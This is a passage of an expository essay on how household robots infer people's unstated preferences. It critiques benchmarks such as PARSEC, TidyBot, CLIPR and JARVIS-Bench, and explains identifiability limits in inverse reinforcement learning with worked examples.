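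NeatNet also carried preferences from one scene to another. Given one person's arrangement of a set of coloured shapes, it arranged a second set and scored 9.58 and 9.72 in two versions of the test, while copying a random training user scored 5.52 and 6.24. But the researchers had told people to make two lines, sorted by either colour or shape, so NeatNet mainly had to carry over a choice between those two options.

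Both NeatNet and collaborative filtering predict what a person wants from the preferences of similar people. This works well for handedness, which divides people into two large groups, but it can't help much with the dead husband's coat, because other people's homes contain nothing comparable.

The simulator could not have produced such a case anyway. People were moving forks that weren't theirs by dragging a mouse, and they didn't have to cook, eat or wash up around the result. These demonstrations took almost no effort, so they show what people consider tidy when asked to tidy, which may be quite different from how they live.

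### What an unbroken vase reveals

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a newly arrived robot can learn from the state of a room even though it hasn't seen anyone arrange it, because people have already shaped the room to suit themselves. In their example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests that she has been avoiding it and wants it unbroken.

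Suppose Alice can reach the door by walking straight over the vase, around it to the left, or around it to the right. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes the direct route 80% of the time and each detour 10% of the time. If she does care, she steps on the vase by accident 2% of the time and takes each detour 49% of the time. The robot doesn't know which way she went, so it adds the probabilities of the two routes that would have left the vase intact. The total is 20% if she doesn't care and 98% if she does. One walk that leaves the vase intact therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by 4.9.

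The general formula has the same form:

p(present room | wants) = Σ p(past | wants), summed over every past that ends in the present room

The probability of each past is the probability of its first situation multiplied, for every later step, by the chance that someone with those wants would act that way and the chance that the world would respond as it did. Shah and colleagues assume that people nearly always take the best action when it is much better than the others, and choose almost at random when the actions are about equally good. The computer then searches for the wants that make the present room most probable.

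They tested this in small simulated rooms laid out on a grid. The robot avoided the vase and, in another room, a toy train. When it found two apples in a basket, it inferred that Alice wanted apples and began picking more. But it walked over a vase in a part of the room that Alice had no reason to cross. That vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so finding it intact did not change the odds that she did, just as watching Nadia's voucher for ten days did not change the odds in that case. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered pasts in which she would have had to walk round the vase.

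A robot can use this reasoning to learn from objects that nobody touches, such as the bedside drawer whose owner keeps it without handles so that visiting children can't open it. Suppose an owner who wanted it mended would have a 10% chance of getting round to it each month. The chance that it would still be broken after two years is about 8% (0.9 to the 24th power), whereas an owner who wanted it that way would certainly have left it. Two years without handles would then multiply the odds that they are missing on purpose by about 12.5. But some people put off repairs. If the monthly chance is only 1%, the drawer would have a 79% chance of still being broken after two years, and the odds would rise by a factor of just 1.3. The robot's conclusion depends on how quickly it assumes people make repairs.

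Shah and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with the apples. When the robot assumed that Alice had been at work much longer than she had, it concluded from her having only two apples that she couldn't care much about them. A robot in a real home would have to estimate whether the family tidied this morning or has only just moved in. It would also need to know how its surroundings behave and which features might matter, both of which the researchers supplied. A robot whose list of features included broken vases but not drawer handles would learn nothing from the drawer.

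The original method has to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to simulate people's actions backwards. Their method could reproduce certain skills of simulated moving bodies from a single snapshot, but the tests didn't involve anything like a furnished room.

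### Learning a household's timetable

A breakfast bowl belongs in the cupboard at seven, on the table at eight and in the sink at nine, so a single snapshot can mislead a robot about where the bowl should be. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, Patel and Chernova (2022) designed a robot that learns these movements and fetches things before anyone asks.

The computer represents the home as a diagram that links each object to its location, such as a bowl to a cupboard or a spoon to a plate. From the current diagram and the time of day, it calculates how likely each object is to be in each location ten minutes later. It then repeats the calculation on its own prediction to look further ahead, ten minutes at a time. If the computer predicts that an object will move within the next half hour, the robot moves it first.

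After 50 days of observations, the system moved 40.5% of the objects the resident was about to use to the right place and 3.8% to the wrong place, and left the other 55.7% where they were. It moved fewer than 1% of the objects the resident wasn't going to use. The best older method in the comparison got 29.4% right and 15.3% wrong. Patel and Chernova think people would prefer a cautious robot to one that keeps moving their belongings. This is plausible, but they did not ask people which they would prefer.

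The residents were simulated. Twenty-one online workers said when they usually eat, clean, watch television and so on, and 23 people supplied step-by-step scripts for these activities. A program then generated random days for five households. Patel and Chernova noted that the workers' schedules contained "idiosyncratic preferences of the individuals". To find common habits, they merged similar schedules and discarded any group of three or fewer. This is a sensible way to build a typical household, but it removes the preferences that a helper can't predict from knowing people in general.

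Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023), in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, improved the system by also telling it what the resident was doing. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted moves that were right (precision) with the share of actual moves that the robot predicted (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a resident moves ten objects and the robot predicts eight moves, five of them correctly, precision is 62.5%, recall is 50% and F1 is about 0.56. The new system raised F1 from 0.43 to 0.57, and to 0.60 when it could ask the resident questions. For toothpaste, which one simulated resident used within a few minutes of the same time each day, F1 was 0.97. For the least regular activities, F1 was 0.43 without questions.

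Patel and colleagues found nothing observable that predicted many of these irregular choices, such as whether the resident would have cereal or oatmeal, so even a robot that sees everything can do no better than chance on them. This is partly because they built the households with a program that picks at random between variations of the same activity. A real person may choose oatmeal because it is cold outside or because the cereal is nearly finished, and a robot could notice either. The experiment can't show how much of real people's behaviour is unpredictable in this way.

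A robot can accurately predict what someone will do without having learned what she wants. For example, a woman sometimes leaves her passport in her jewellery box and then can't find it. A robot that correctly predicts she will put it there may still not have learned where she wants it kept.

### Newer systems and real people's choices

Collaborative filtering and NeatNet are now mainly of historical interest. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, compared them with methods that use large language models, using a test they call PARSEC. They hired 72 people online to arrange household objects on screen in a pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, bedroom dresser or display shelf. Each person arranged six different sets of objects in the same piece of furniture. Each method was given five of these arrangements, and sometimes part of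 the sixth, and had to place the remaining objects.

Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, later ran their own system, APOLLO, on the same test.

| Method | How it uses the person's arrangements | Objects on the right surface |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | Compares them with other people's | 28% |
| NeatNet | Compresses them into a vector | 28% |
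| TidyBot | A language model writes rules from one arrangement | 44% |
| APRICOT, without its usual questions | A language model describes the person's preferences in words | 53% |
| ContextSortLM | A language model lists every acceptable place for each kind of object | 59% |
| APOLLO's personal model on its own | Learns from this person's arrangements only | 59% |
| APOLLO | Adds a language model when the personal model is unsure | 61% |

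NeatNet's 28% is partly due to a shortage of training data, since it had to learn each piece of furniture separately from a few people. The language models didn't train on any of these arrangements, but they had already learned from other text that ketchup and mustard go together, which is a large advantage when there are only five examples to learn from.

APOLLO's personal model has no such knowledge and learns only from one person's earlier choices. Surprisingly, it did as well on average as a language model that could combine those choices with common sense. It starts from scratch for each person and gives every object and surface a list of 32 numbers. In training, the computer removes objects from the person's earlier arrangements and adjusts the numbers until the model can put them back. The model scores each possible placement by how well the object's numbers match the surface, what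 is already on it, and the scene as a whole, then turns the scores into probabilities.

APOLLO combines the two using the gap between the personal model's two most probable surfaces. If the model gives a jar a 50% chance of belonging on the top shelf and 30% on the one below, the gap is 20 percentage points. That is above the threshold of 15, so the jar goes on the top shelf. If the chances were 42% and 38%, APOLLO would use the language model's choice instead, as it did for 23% of objects.

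The combination gained only two points over either part alone. Even that gain may be overstated, since Collin and Ayub appear to have chosen the threshold by trying different values on the same predictions. Both parts may have been close to the limit set by people's own inconsistency, which would explain why two such different sources of knowledge didn't correct more of each other's mistakes. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that real people's arrangements were less uniform than artificial ones that followed fixed rules, and they describe someone who puts the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions. But nobody arranged the same set of objects twice, so we don't know how consistent each person would be on this test.

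Both papers also omit a population baseline, which would show how well a language model does when it knows nothing about the person. The 61% is therefore an observer's accuracy with no figure on either side for comparison, as if we had only the helper's 70 from Ana's results.

An error on this test may also be harmless. When several shelves are identical, people often care more about which things are kept together than about which shelf they are on. Ramachandruni and Chernova showed some of the predicted arrangements to 108 online raters, who judged whether each fitted the person's earlier arrangements. The raters tolerated most variations but objected when irrelevant objects took up the easy-to-reach shelves. They approved of APRICOT's arrangements more than ContextSortLM's on two of the three types of furniture, even though APRICOT was less accurate. The raters were strangers, though, and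 the people who made the original arrangements never saw the results.

### When a robot should leave something out

All these tests assume that every object belongs somewhere in the furniture, but a real helper will come across things that don't. APOLLO can decline to place an object because it treats "unplaced" as one more surface. If someone has repeatedly left toys out of the office, the model can learn to do the same. Leaving an object unplaced is a judgement about where it belongs, not a sign of doubt. When APOLLO is unsure, it uses the language model and never asks the resident.

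Collin and Ayub had no human data that included such decisions, so they had a language model play ten types of resident. One type wants every surface full, and another keeps everything within easy reach. In this test, APOLLO made the right decision 39% of the time, compared with 25% for ContextSortLM. APOLLO found the right place for 25% of the objects that had one and correctly left out 47% of those that didn't.

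The overall score is less impressive when compared with what a robot that does nothing would get. Averaged over the ten types, the residents left about 30% of the objects unplaced, so a robot that never placed anything would have scored roughly 30%. For the most selective type, it would have scored about 72%, against APOLLO's 77%. The researchers had adjusted how often the residents left things unplaced by randomly dropping 60% of the objects that the language model had not placed. They say that the residents' choices are not validated human preferences.

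### Tests with real rooms

Much of the recent work still relies on simulated homes. *O-STaR* (2026), a system for finding objects, was tested on simulated scenes and on the three artificial households from Patel and colleagues' 2023 paper. *Dynamic Objects Relocalization in Changing Environments with Flow Matching* (2025) also learned routines from generated data and left real homes to future work. *ECHO* (2026) comes a little closer to real homes, with 3,805 simulated episodes of people carrying objects through 115 digitally scanned buildings. The task is to infer where each object is going, and knowing what the object is often isn't enough because several surfaces are plausible.

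Repeated observations of real rooms exist, but labelling them is slow because someone has to match each object across all the visits. For *LT-Mem* (2026), researchers tracked ten objects over ten visits to each of two labs and recorded every time an object moved, disappeared or returned. They knew of no other dataset that combined such records with matched maps of each visit, a lasting identity for every object and questions about what had changed.

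*Which Objects Stay?* (November 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability that each object will still be in place at the next visit, counting a shift of 20 cm or more as a move. One of its tests used repeated scans of 47 real indoor environments. These estimates would help a robot decide which parts of its map to trust. But a robot could correctly predict every day that the microwave on a family's hall table would stay there and still not know what its owner meant to do with it.

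## Do tests of preference learning include wants that nobody states?

Researchers score a robot's guess about what somebody wants by comparing it with a correct answer. PARSEC took its correct answers from shelves that real people had arranged. More often, researchers make the answers up, generate them with a language model or collect them with a questionnaire. A robot can then score well by working out wants that somebody has already put into words, and researchers may learn little from the score about wants that nobody has stated.

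### TidyBot and the rule about light clothes

In 2023 it was a new idea to have a language model work out where a particular person keeps things. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, built a robot whose user types a few examples of where objects go. A language model turns the examples into a general rule, and the robot applies the rule to objects the user hasn't mentioned. One user's examples are:

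- yellow shirt: drawer
- white socks: drawer
- dark purple shirt: closet
- black shirt: closet

The model sums up these examples as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. It then puts a white shirt and a beige shirt in the drawer, and black socks and navy socks in the closet. Without any examples, it puts the same socks in the drawer and the same shirts in the closet. This is sensible, but all four placements are wrong under the colour rule.

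The examples are equally consistent with the rule "dark shirts go in the closet and everything else goes in the drawer," which would put the black and navy socks in the drawer. We can't ask the user which rule is right, because the researchers invented the user.

They invented 96 such scenarios, set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each has two to five places to put things, with two example objects and two test objects for each place. Most scenarios involve sorting objects by category, such as clothes and toys. Some involve sorting by an attribute, such as material, or by function, such as winter and summer clothes.

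| What the language model had to go on | Test objects in the right place |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 45.6% |
| The examples, without summing them up | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Guessing at random would score roughly 30%, so common sense helps a little and the examples help a lot. In the last row, a short written summary is enough to place 97.5% of the objects, so these users have almost no wants that such a summary would leave out, such as wanting a bedspread to hang in a certain way.

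Wu and colleagues also asked 40 people from their own institutions to compare TidyBot's placements in 24 scenarios with those of a rival method, which put each object with the most similar example. Participants preferred TidyBot's placements 46.9% of the time and the rival's 19.1%, and otherwise had no preference. They favoured whichever method was closer to the benchmark's answers 82.2% of the time, or 95.4% if "equally good" counts as agreement. They evidently read the examples much as the researchers had intended. But they were judging which placements fitted the examples, and nobody asked them where they would want their own things put.

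On the real robot, TidyBot put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. An overhead camera found 92.5% of the objects, the robot recognised the category of 95.5% of those, and it completed the movement for 96.2%. These three rates multiply to 85.0%, so they account for all the failures. The language model chose the right place for every object the camera found. A robot with better vision and movement could therefore approach 100% on this test without any more information about what people want.

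### Wants that the robot reads in its instructions

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current robot models can carry out a task the way somebody prefers. A simulated robot receives an instruction, such as "put the mug on the table", and a written preference. The 37 preferences include moving faster, picking a mug up by its handle and choosing dairy products.

The researchers included a preference only if they could express it in language, measure it automatically, reuse it across tasks, and apply it in the existing simulated scenes without changing the task's goal. They left out preferences that a robot would have to infer from past interactions, and they acknowledge that their measurements can't represent private or highly subjective ones. The bedspread would be left out because that preference can't be put into words, and the coat on its hook would be included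 only if somebody had already told the robot about it.

A robot's preference score is the average of this product over all its attempts:

score for one attempt = task completed (0 or 1) × how well it met the preference (0, ¼, ¾ or 1)

Robots still have trouble following preferences that people state explicitly. The best model without special training, π0.5, completed 97.6% of tasks when there was no preference to follow. With stated preferences, it completed 66.7% and its preference score was 37.9%. When the preference was about how to handle an object, it completed every task but scored only 25%. Training on demonstrations raised the overall preference score to 82.5%, but in unfamiliar layouts the score was 28.4%.

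One part of the benchmark leaves the preference unsaid. The robot is told that the mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, but it isn't told to use the handle. The best training method scored 70.1% on prompts of this general kind, though some of them kept the key words. This skill is useful, but nearly everyone would want the robot to avoid the hot part, so it is closer to sparing the family's cat than to finding the right shelf for a cup.

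Fifteen people rated how plausible it was that a household would have the preferences, and the average was 8.35 out of 10. Plausibility is an easy standard to meet, since someone can believe that a household somewhere prefers green objects without preferring them herself.

### Hidden preferences of invented people

Someone who asks for a drink may have a favourite, even if several drinks would meet the request. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, call such preferences latent, meaning hidden. Their system, CLIPR, has a short conversation with the user, writes a numbered list of rules and uses it to choose between actions.

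They tested it on three existing collections of household tasks. None recorded what one person would choose across all the tasks, so the researchers invented a user for each collection.

For AmbiK, a set of kitchen tasks, the researchers replaced different people's conflicting answers with a single character who follows 57 rules, such as preferring ceramic plates to plastic ones. In a set of fetching tasks, the user has fixed rankings, with Coke above Pepsi and Pepsi above Sprite.

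To create the "latent user" for Housekeep, the researchers counted how often people had accepted each place for each kind of object, and made the most common place the user's preference. Pans, for example, go in the top cabinet. These preferences are the population baseline, so a machine that knew the most commonly accepted places would get full marks without learning anything about an individual.

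| Tasks | No information about the user | TidyBot's method | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiK | 50.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Housekeep | 28.0% | 35.5% | 47.8% |
| Fetching objects | 30.8% | 31.0% | 67.1% |

A language model played the user and answered CLIPR's questions. Its instructions gave it a list of preferences, told it that it had no others, and forbade it to invent any. If a question went beyond the list, the model was to express uncertainty or say that it didn't really care. All of this user's wants were therefore already in writing, whereas a real resident also has unspoken ones. Hyk and Saisubramanian write that they measure how well a method recovers a known profile, and do not test whether the profiles resemble the preferences of real individuals.

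The researchers also tested CLIPR with 30 people aged 18 to 30. After asking up to five questions, it chose correctly in 84.0% of kitchen scenarios of familiar kinds and 87.3% of those of unfamiliar kinds. All but one participant agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately. This is encouraging, but the scenarios varied along seven dimensions that the researchers had chosen, such as whether a drink was hot or cold. Participants may also have agreed with every rule on the list without noticing what was missing.

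### What "implicit" means in JARVIS-Bench

JARVIS-Bench comes much closer to real life. In *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people log their meals, sleep, work, shopping and so on in a phone app for 28 to 44 days. The final set includes 42 of the 70 people who enrolled. Each of them also answered 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about their preferences in eight areas of life. The main test is to predict these answers from the person's record.

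The researchers used a questionnaire to establish people's implicit preferences, so the participants stated all of them. The preferences are implicit in the sense that the record doesn't state them. The questionnaire misses any preference that people couldn't recognise among four options, didn't want to reveal or weren't asked about.

The logs had gaps, which language models filled with invented events until about half of the record was synthetic. One model summarized each participant's questionnaire answers, and models then used the summary to write events that hinted at those answers, such as a late dinner or a sigh after a meeting. Participants reviewed a sample of these events and had to confirm that the finished record was a plausible stretch of their own life.

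The 54 language models in the study averaged 34.8% with no information about the person, compared with 25% for random guessing. They averaged 47.2% with the full record. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored 55.0% with the full record and 73.2% when it also had a profile of the person and the summary of their answers.

These results suggest that a month of someone's life reveals a good deal about their preferences, but the scores were much weaker when Zhang and colleagues reran the test for four models with the invented events removed.

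| Model | No information | Real events only | Real and invented events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

The events people had really logged added 3.4 percentage points to Gemini 3 Pro's score, and the invented events added another 11.0. The researchers conclude that the invented events make the evidence denser but don't create it. It seems at least as plausible that most of the improvement came from hints by a model that had seen a summary of the answers. Removing half the events also leaves less to learn from, and longer or fuller real logs might have made up some of the difference. GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the four models, so we don't know how much of its 55.0% depends on the invented events.

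The study also lacks two of the reference points used for Ana. The researchers didn't measure how well a stranger would do, because a stranger can't know someone's preferences better than that person does. That is true, but a stranger's score would supply the population baseline. They also treat each person's answers as a 100% ceiling, although in the kitchen experiment people repeated only about 53% of their own ratings. The 27 points that GPT-6 Astra missed could come from stable preferences it failed to work out, or from questions that the participants would answer differently next month.

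### Can stated wants stand in for unstated ones?

Tests like these seem unable to measure unstated wants. Researchers can mark a guess only if they have the correct answer, and in all four tests the correct answers were wants that someone had written down or picked from a list. The tests therefore leave out wants that people can't describe, won't reveal or haven't thought to mention. A machine could score 100% and still take a dead husband's coat to a charity shop when his widow wanted to keep it.

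Tests of preference learning may leave out much of what people want but don't state. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them and then rated real answers. Features the survey never mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as the study's measures of the seven qualities. Homes are different, but a questionnaire about tidiness could miss things in the same way. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) adds that tests using invented characters and simulated users may overestimate what systems can do.

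A defender of these tests can reply that whether anyone has stated a want doesn't matter for learning it, so long as the want follows a simple pattern. A man who has always kept his light clothes in the drawer without noticing leaves the same evidence as one who could state the rule. If most unstated wants are like his, TidyBot's invented users are good practice for real ones. Some real arrangements do follow simple patterns, such as one Ramachandruni and Chernova show with mementos on the left shelf and baskets on the right. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) also reports that arrangements based on four considerations, including practicality and habit, matched people's preferences.

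But TidyBot's method, which scored 91.2% on the invented users, put only 44% of objects on the right surface when Ramachandruni and Chernova tried it on real people's arrangements. Part of the drop must be due to the harder test, which often had several identical shelves. Even so, real people are probably less orderly than the invented ones.

The reply could also be right about most objects and still miss the ones that matter. Suppose 90 of the 100 things in a home follow simple rules and the other 10 are exceptions, like the bedside drawer without handles. A robot that has learned all the rules will be right about only 90 things, but it will score 100% on a test whose answers come from the rules. If the residents care most about the exceptions, the test leaves out the mistakes that would make them stop using the robot.

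### Holding out what residents say only when something goes wrong

An experiment could settle much of this by using wants that residents reveal only when they correct a mistake. Nobody seems to have run one in people's homes, but it might work like this.

1. Residents of 50 homes spend an evening telling an interviewer everything a helper should know, and then agree to a month of recording.
2. The researchers hide a third of the stated wants, chosen at random. They give the rest to each system they are testing, along with the recordings, and the systems then stop learning.
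3. A separate helper, guided only by common sense, works in each home for several weeks. Whenever a resident corrects it, the researchers note what the resident wanted instead.
4. The researchers discard any correction that follows from something the resident said in the interview. They then present each system with the situations that led to the remaining corrections and ask what it would have done.

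The test uses a separate helper so that every system faces the same mistakes. If each system generated its own corrections, the best one would make the fewest mistakes and so get the hardest questions.

The common-sense helper gets every corrected want wrong by design, so a fair comparison uses only the hidden stated wants that it would also have got wrong. If a system gets 60% of those right and 55% of the corrected wants right, then unstated wants mostly follow patterns that the system can learn, and the existing tests are a reasonable substitute. If it gets only 15% of the corrected wants right, the existing tests are measuring an easier kind of want.

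The experiment should include questions about decisions that residents had inspected and approved, because a system that always left everything alone would get full marks whenever a resident said "don't touch that". Residents also let many mistakes pass, and a weekly walk round the house with a researcher would catch some of these. Repeating a few mistakes a month later would show whether people make the same correction twice. The helper should show residents its plan before doing anything it can't undo.

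Parts of this design already exist. In *AcCoRD* (2026), simulated shoppers keep certain preferences to themselves until the assistant mentions the relevant detail. This imitates how a mistake can bring a want to mind, but somebody had to write the want into the shopper's instructions first. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) used 876 corrections by real users to learn what people value in a robot's behaviour, so collecting corrections on this scale is feasible.

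Even this experiment would miss some private wants. For example, a resident who finds that the helper has tidied the drawer where she keeps her hospital letters may say nothing and move them somewhere else.

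## When does behaviour leave a person's wants undetermined?

A helper in a real home has no list of correct answers, so it has to infer what a resident wants from what she does. For example, a hypothetical resident called Hana works upstairs in the evenings and leaves her mug on the desk every night. She may want it there in the morning, she may be saving herself a walk to the kitchen, or she may never think about it. Researchers have worked out a good deal about when watching can show which explanation is right, and some of their findings hold even for an observer who sees everything she does.

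### The inverse problem

To state the problem exactly, researchers describe a home as a set of states and actions. A state is an arrangement of everything that matters, such as "mug on the desk, Hana upstairs, dishwasher running". An action is something Hana can do in that state, and a transition function gives the probability of each state that might follow. A reward function R scores every step. Later steps usually count for less, so each is multiplied by a further factor of γ, a discount between 0 and 1:

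value of a plan = R(step 1) + γ × R(step 2) + γ² × R(step 3) + …

A policy lists what Hana would do in every state. The inverse problem is to infer from her policy the R that produced it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this also takes a behavioural model, a rule for how someone with given wants acts. The simplest rule is that people always choose the best action. A more forgiving one, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more likely:

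chance of an action = e^(β × value of that action) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all actions

Here β measures how carefully the person chooses. If leaving the mug is worth 2 to Hana, taking it down is worth 0 and β is 1, she leaves it 88% of the time. She would also leave it 88% of the time if leaving it were worth 4 and β were 0.5, so how often she leaves it cannot distinguish a strong want pursued carelessly from a weaker one pursued carefully.

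Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that in economic models people do choose the best action, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see all their reasons. On this view, the 12% of nights when Hana takes the mug down aren't lapses.

### Many reward functions fit one policy

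In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because if Hana doesn't care about anything, whatever she does is as good as the alternatives. Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that observing someone in more places can't rule this out.

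Behaviour also leaves the units of a person's wants ambiguous. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This doesn't matter for a helper with one resident, but it could matter in a shared home, where a helper may need to know which of two people cares more.

A less obvious ambiguity comes from reward shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a designer can change a reward function as follows without changing which policy is best:

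R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it, and Φ assigns any number you like to each state. Suppose Hana's dirty mug is on the desk. She can wash it at the sink and then put it on the shelf, or put it straight on the shelf unwashed. Let γ be 0.9 and Φ be 2 for the desk, 10 for the sink and 0 for the shelf, where the task ends.

| Step | R | Added by shaping | R′ |
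|---|---|---|---|
| Desk to sink | −1 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 6 |
| Sink to shelf | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Desk straight to shelf | 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |

Under R, washing the mug first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10, or 8, and skipping the wash is worth 4. Under R′ they are worth 6 and 2. Both plans have lost 2, the value of Φ at the desk, so washing is still better by 4. Plans with the same starting state always lose the same amount, because each later state's Φ is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the starting value.

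Yet R and R′ describe different wants. Under R, Hana dislikes the trip to the sink but makes it because she wants a clean mug on the shelf. Under R′, she enjoys the trip and doesn't care whether the mug reaches the shelf.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the current form of the result, that behaviour in one environment fixes the reward only up to shaping "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward can take any value in situations the person never gets into. For example, if a camera has only recorded Hana's spare room empty, the footage gives no evidence of how she would want it arranged for a guest.

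### When the ambiguity matters

A helper doesn't need to know whether Hana enjoys walking to the sink if it will wash the mug either way. Under Skalse and Abate's test, an ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the reward functions that fit the behaviour lead to the same decision.

By this test, shaping is harmless as long as nothing changes. Skalse and Abate prove that if Hana is Boltzmann-rational and the helper's model of her is right, every reward function that fits her behaviour ranks all possible plans in the same order. If she instead always chooses the best action, her behaviour reveals which plan is best but usually not how she ranks the others. For example, if she has always put the blue cup on its own shelf, her behaviour gives no clue about where it should go when that shelf is full.

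The guarantee no longer holds when the helper's circumstances differ from the resident's. If a robot uses a discount of 0.4 instead of 0.9, washing the mug under R is worth −1 + 0.4 × 10, or 3, which is less than the 4 for skipping the wash. Under R′, washing is still worth 6, against 2 for skipping. A robot that learned R therefore puts a dirty mug on the shelf, while one that learned R′ washes it, although both learned from the same behaviour and fitted it perfectly.

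A robot's hands also differ from the resident's. Suppose Hana carries wine glasses to the kitchen on a tray and breaks one on 10% of trips. She may value a safe trip at 10 and a breakage at −50, for an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. Or she may not mind breakages and value every trip at 4. She carries the tray in both cases, so watching her do it doesn't show whether she minds. But a robot that breaks a glass on 30% of trips would average 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50, or −8, if she minds, and still 4 if she doesn't. It should leave the glasses alone if she minds and fetch them if she doesn't. Hearing her swear when a glass broke would help the robot only if it already knew what swearing meant.

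Skalse and Abate prove that this problem can arise after any change in the transition function, however small. After any such change, some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as far apart as the paper's measure allows. The same holds for any change in the discount, if the person's actions affect what happens next. These are worst-case results, and a sensible learner might never consider the most extreme candidates. Still, a household robot will nearly always have a different body from the person it learned from, so it can't rely on a guarantee that holds only when conditions stay the same.

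### Rational, anti-rational or mechanical

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how Hana turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They represent a person's wants as a reward function and call the process that turns it into behaviour a planner. The planner includes the person's good sense, biases and forgetfulness. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

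Even if an observer knew exactly what a person would do in every situation, several explanations of that behaviour would still fit perfectly.

| Explanation | How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fairly sensibly, with human failings | R |
| Anti-rational | By applying the same planner to the opposite of what she wants | −R |
| Mechanical | She acts the same way whatever she wants | Nothing |
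| Self-fulfilling | She takes whatever scores most right now | To do exactly what she does |

An anti-rational person, who picks the option she wants least, can behave exactly like a rational one. Suppose the shelf is worth 3 to Hana and the desk 1. If she picks the higher score, she puts the mug on the shelf. If the shelf is instead worth −3 and the desk −1, and she picks the lower score, she still puts the mug on the shelf. The two minus signs cancel in every home and every situation, so no change of circumstances will show which explanation is right.

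Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour, because one can always invent a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour. A helper that took all of these possibilities seriously couldn't protect itself by acting cautiously, because whatever it did, under some reward function it would fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out these explanations, however silly they seem, by preferring simpler ones. Scientists routinely use that preference, and it usually works against similar results. The two measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Their argument has four steps.

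1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can work out the behaviour by running one on the other. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer can build the mechanical and self-fulfilling explanations from that description with a few extra lines, which makes them about as short as an explanation can be.
3. Turning the ordinary explanation into the anti-rational one takes only two minus signs, so they are about equally long.
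4. The ordinary explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. That is extra information, so it is longer than the mechanical one.

The last step could matter a great deal. In an invented example, the mechanical explanation takes 1,010 bits and the ordinary one 1,030. If each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, the mechanical one starts out 2^20, or about a million, times more probable. Observation can't reduce these odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

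The second and third steps require a reasonable programming language. A language could be designed so that the true explanation was a single character, and choosing the simplest explanation would then find it. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such languages by requiring that the conversions between explanations be short, which seems to be true in ordinary languages.

The fourth step is a conjecture. The argument for it is that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, that even one person's view can differ between occasions, and that nobody has found a simple formula for separating wants from mistakes. This seems plausible but is far from a proof. The third step doesn't depend on the conjecture, so even if it is false, we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Hana wants from its exact opposite.

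Nobody would build a robot that suspected its owner of being anti-rational, and people judge each other's wants successfully all the time, as Armstrong and Mindermann would agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observing behaviour. A robot needs somebody to supply it with these assumptions.

In a home, the serious cases are small and don't require anyone to be anti-rational. When the woman sometimes leaves her passport in her jewellery box, a helper has to decide whether she wants it there or has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker, in which Alice calls a bet against Bob. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the winning hand.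 These aims are opposites, but either could lead her to call. Someone who knew how she reached the decision could tell which aim she had.

### A mug on a desk

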